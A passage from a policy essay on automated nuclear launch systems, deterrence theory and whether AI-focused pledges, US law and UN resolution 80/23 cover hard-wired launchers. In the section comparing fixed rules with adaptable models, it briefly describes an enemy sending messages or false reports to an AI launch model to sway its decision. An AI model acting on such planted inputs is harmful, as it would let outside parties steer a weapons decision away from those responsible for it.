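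In the first British experiment, automation raised the average estimate of q by 12.3 points and of a by slightly more than 13. The gap between them hardly changed, so by this calculation automation gave people no extra reason to comply, but they still became more reluctant to cross the line. Some may have found the whole situation more frightening. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could make a country back down, but backing down for that reason makes sense only if it would lead Russia to switch the machine off.

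The enemy must also believe that the machine exists. The experiments removed this problem by having intelligence agencies confirm it. Suppose instead that the threatened country thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the machine is real. If a real machine would fire 90 per cent of the time and a human leader only 10 per cent, the overall chance is

0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%

Even a claim that is probably false would triple the perceived risk in this invented case. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that this makes bluffing attractive. It also gives opponents a reason to disbelieve all such claims. A state could test its system in public or describe it privately to its opponent. It would be unlikely to share the source code, since the opponent might find a weakness.

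Schwartz and Horowitz argue that recent advances in frontier AI could make a claim of automated launch seem technically credible. But engineers could already build a launch circuit in the 1970s, and the main reason to doubt such a claim has always been that a ruler seems unlikely to accept being unable to stop a launch. The claim might be more convincing from an autocrat who is known to distrust his own army, a description that fits Kim Jong Un better than Pakistan's generals.

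The experiments provide little direct evidence about either country. They tested a large nuclear power's threat to protect a conquest, while a weaker nuclear state is mainly trying to deter an attack on itself. A threat to retaliate against such an attack is already easier to believe, so a machine may add less to its credibility.

### A fixed rule or an adaptable model?

For Schelling's purpose, a fixed rule is usually better because it will not change its response, and the enemy can know exactly what would trigger it and so how to avoid it. Schwartz and Horowitz write that computers "do not care" whether a launch would be irrational unless their programming makes them. That is true of a relay but much less certain of a language model, which developers reward for answers that people approve of. The models that Jensen and colleagues tested rarely chose nuclear use, and an enemy who knew this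 might well gamble that such a model would refuse. The enemy might also try to persuade the model not to fire by sending it messages or false reports.

An adaptable model has an advantage where a rule is easy to evade. Putin's threat in the scenario covers missiles and strike aircraft, so NATO could send artillery or ground troops without triggering it. A model could classify these as violations of the threat's intent, but the enemy could then no longer tell which actions were safe. This uncertainty leaves more to chance, as Schelling's climber does at the edge of the cliff, but that includes the chance of a launch against a country that has complied. In the inequality, an unpredictable model raises *a* as well as *q*.

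Neither a rule-based system nor a frontier AI system commits its owner to carrying out a threat if the owner keeps a hidden off switch. If the owner has removed the switch, they cannot stop the system from acting on a false alarm.

### What the pledges and laws cover

If fixed rules are well suited to running a doomsday machine, a pledge that covers only AI would miss an important danger. The main texts differ on whether to cover rule-based systems too, and sometimes a single text is inconsistent from one paragraph to the next.

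On 16 November 2024, China and the United States affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The promise came in a discussion of military AI but mentions no technology, so on the most natural reading a hard-wired launcher with no crew would break it. However, because the promise does not specify when a human must decide, a lawyer could argue that the leader who turned the system on had already made the decision.

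France and Britain promise more broadly to keep human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "executing" closes most of that gap, since a machine that sends the launch order by itself is executing the decision. War on the Rocks describes a similar US commitment, in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, as a formal and unequivocal promise to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear use.

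In the US defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. A launcher made of relays would also violate that principle, but Congress mentioned only AI. A 2023 bill that lapsed, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, named AI in its title but would have banned funding for autonomous weapons systems without meaningful human control, which need not use machine learning.

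The most detailed international text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In paragraph 1, the Assembly demands human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The word "including" means that the demand also covers systems without AI.

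In paragraph 2, by contrast, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies promising that command systems "that integrate artificial intelligence" will stay under human control and will not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons. A state could publish that promise and still build a hard-wired dead hand. It could even argue that a dead hand initiates nothing, because it only carries out a leader's earlier decision.

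It is also unclear which states paragraph 2 addresses, because the resolution does not define "nuclear-weapon state". In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the term means a state that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. This includes the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, but not North Korea, Pakistan, India or Israel. If the treaty's definition applies, the weaker states fall outside the only paragraph that asks governments to write down a policy.

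| Text | Would a hard-wired launcher with no crew contradict it? | North Korea and Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, 2024 | Yes, unless switching it on counts as the decision | Not parties |
| French and British policy | Yes | Not parties |
| US defence act, fiscal year 2025 | Not directly; the warning is about AI | Not applicable |
| UN resolution 80/23, paragraph 1 | Yes | North Korea voted against the resolution; Pakistan abstained |
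| UN resolution 80/23, paragraph 2 | No, if it contains no AI | The same vote; may not be addressed |

A Soviet-style system in which a crew carries out the final step would probably satisfy all of these texts, though a strict reader might question how much real control the officers in a sealed bunker have.

The Assembly adopted the non-binding resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States as the nine against. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

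*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from the Singapore research institute RSIS, gives some of their reasons. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan objected that the resolution ignored AI risks outside nuclear command and overlooked differences in how nuclear states run their systems and how much they disclose. A government that keeps its nuclear thresholds vague on purpose does not welcome a request to publish its procedures, whatever technology it uses.

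Pakistan, however, endorsed the 2024 document on military AI that calls for human control of nuclear use. North Korea has made no comparable public pledge, and its law provides for a strike to be launched "automatically".

### The proposals of 2026

In their August article, Schwartz and Horowitz call for a binding multilateral agreement to prohibit automated nuclear launch, with each member also writing the ban into its domestic law. Because the ban would apply to automation, it would cover relays as well as trained models. They concede that verifying compliance might be impossible, but argue that states would still face worse consequences for cheating if they had made a formal promise. They also suggest that governments announce in advance that they will sanction any state they catch building such a system. That threat would do little to deter North Korea, which is already under heavy sanctions.

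On 4 December 2026, at a UN conference that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on those states to keep their weapons under human control. According to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report, they also warned about AI and other new technologies in command and early-warning systems. The demand for human control would cover a hard-wired dead hand, but the warning would not, because relays are not a new technology.

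Other proposals focus on how to put human control into practice. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn this broad principle into operational safeguards. RSIS notes that governments have not yet agreed on what counts as control or oversight. Without an agreed definition, the requirement would be met equally by a president who has ten minutes and the raw sensor data and by an officer who has ten seconds and a red light.

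### Has the attention to AI helped?

There is a good case that the word "AI" has made a difference. Human control of nuclear weapons used to be a subject for specialists, and AI has brought it to the attention of heads of government. The American and Chinese presidents reached their understanding on it when their governments agreed on little else in arms control. At the UN, Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* reported in 2025 that more delegations than ever were worried about AI in nuclear command. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* also linked the committee's 115 to 8 vote for the resolution to growing international concern. Paragraph 1 of the resolution shows that a debate about AI can produce a demand that covers every kind of machine. The General Assembly also put the subject on its 2026 agenda, which gives governments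 a regular occasion to discuss it.

The opposing case begins with the reasons nuclear states gave for their votes. The United States, Britain and France said they could not support the resolution because it did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command. China's reasoning was similar. All four had already promised human control, so the part about AI gave them grounds to reject or abstain on a principle they accept. They might have found another objection to a resolution that left AI out, since nuclear powers rarely let others set rules for them. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from an Indian think tank, attributes the resolution's limits to rivalry and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states, which would remain whatever the resolution's title.

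Attention to AI has also shaped what governments are asked to promise. Paragraph 2 calls for a policy on systems that contain AI, but not on older automation. RSIS defines AI in this setting as systems trained on large datasets, "rather than those based on pre-programmed rules". Under that definition, Russia could modernise Perimeter and remove its crew, and paragraph 2 would not apply. Under SIPRI's broader definition it would apply, so two governments could disagree about whether one of them had broken the promise.

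The attention to AI has probably done more good than harm, because the harm comes mostly from how agreements are worded and is easy to fix. Negotiators could replace "systems that integrate artificial intelligence" with "any automatic system, whatever its technology". They could also require a person to give the launch order after the events that prompt it, so that a government could not count turning on a machine as the human decision.

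Even that wording would leave out pre-delegation and standing orders, because a person gives the order in both. These are the arrangements that North Korea and Pakistan have most reason to choose. Limiting them would require rules about who may launch, on what evidence and after how long a wait, and no government has proposed such rules in the debate about AI.
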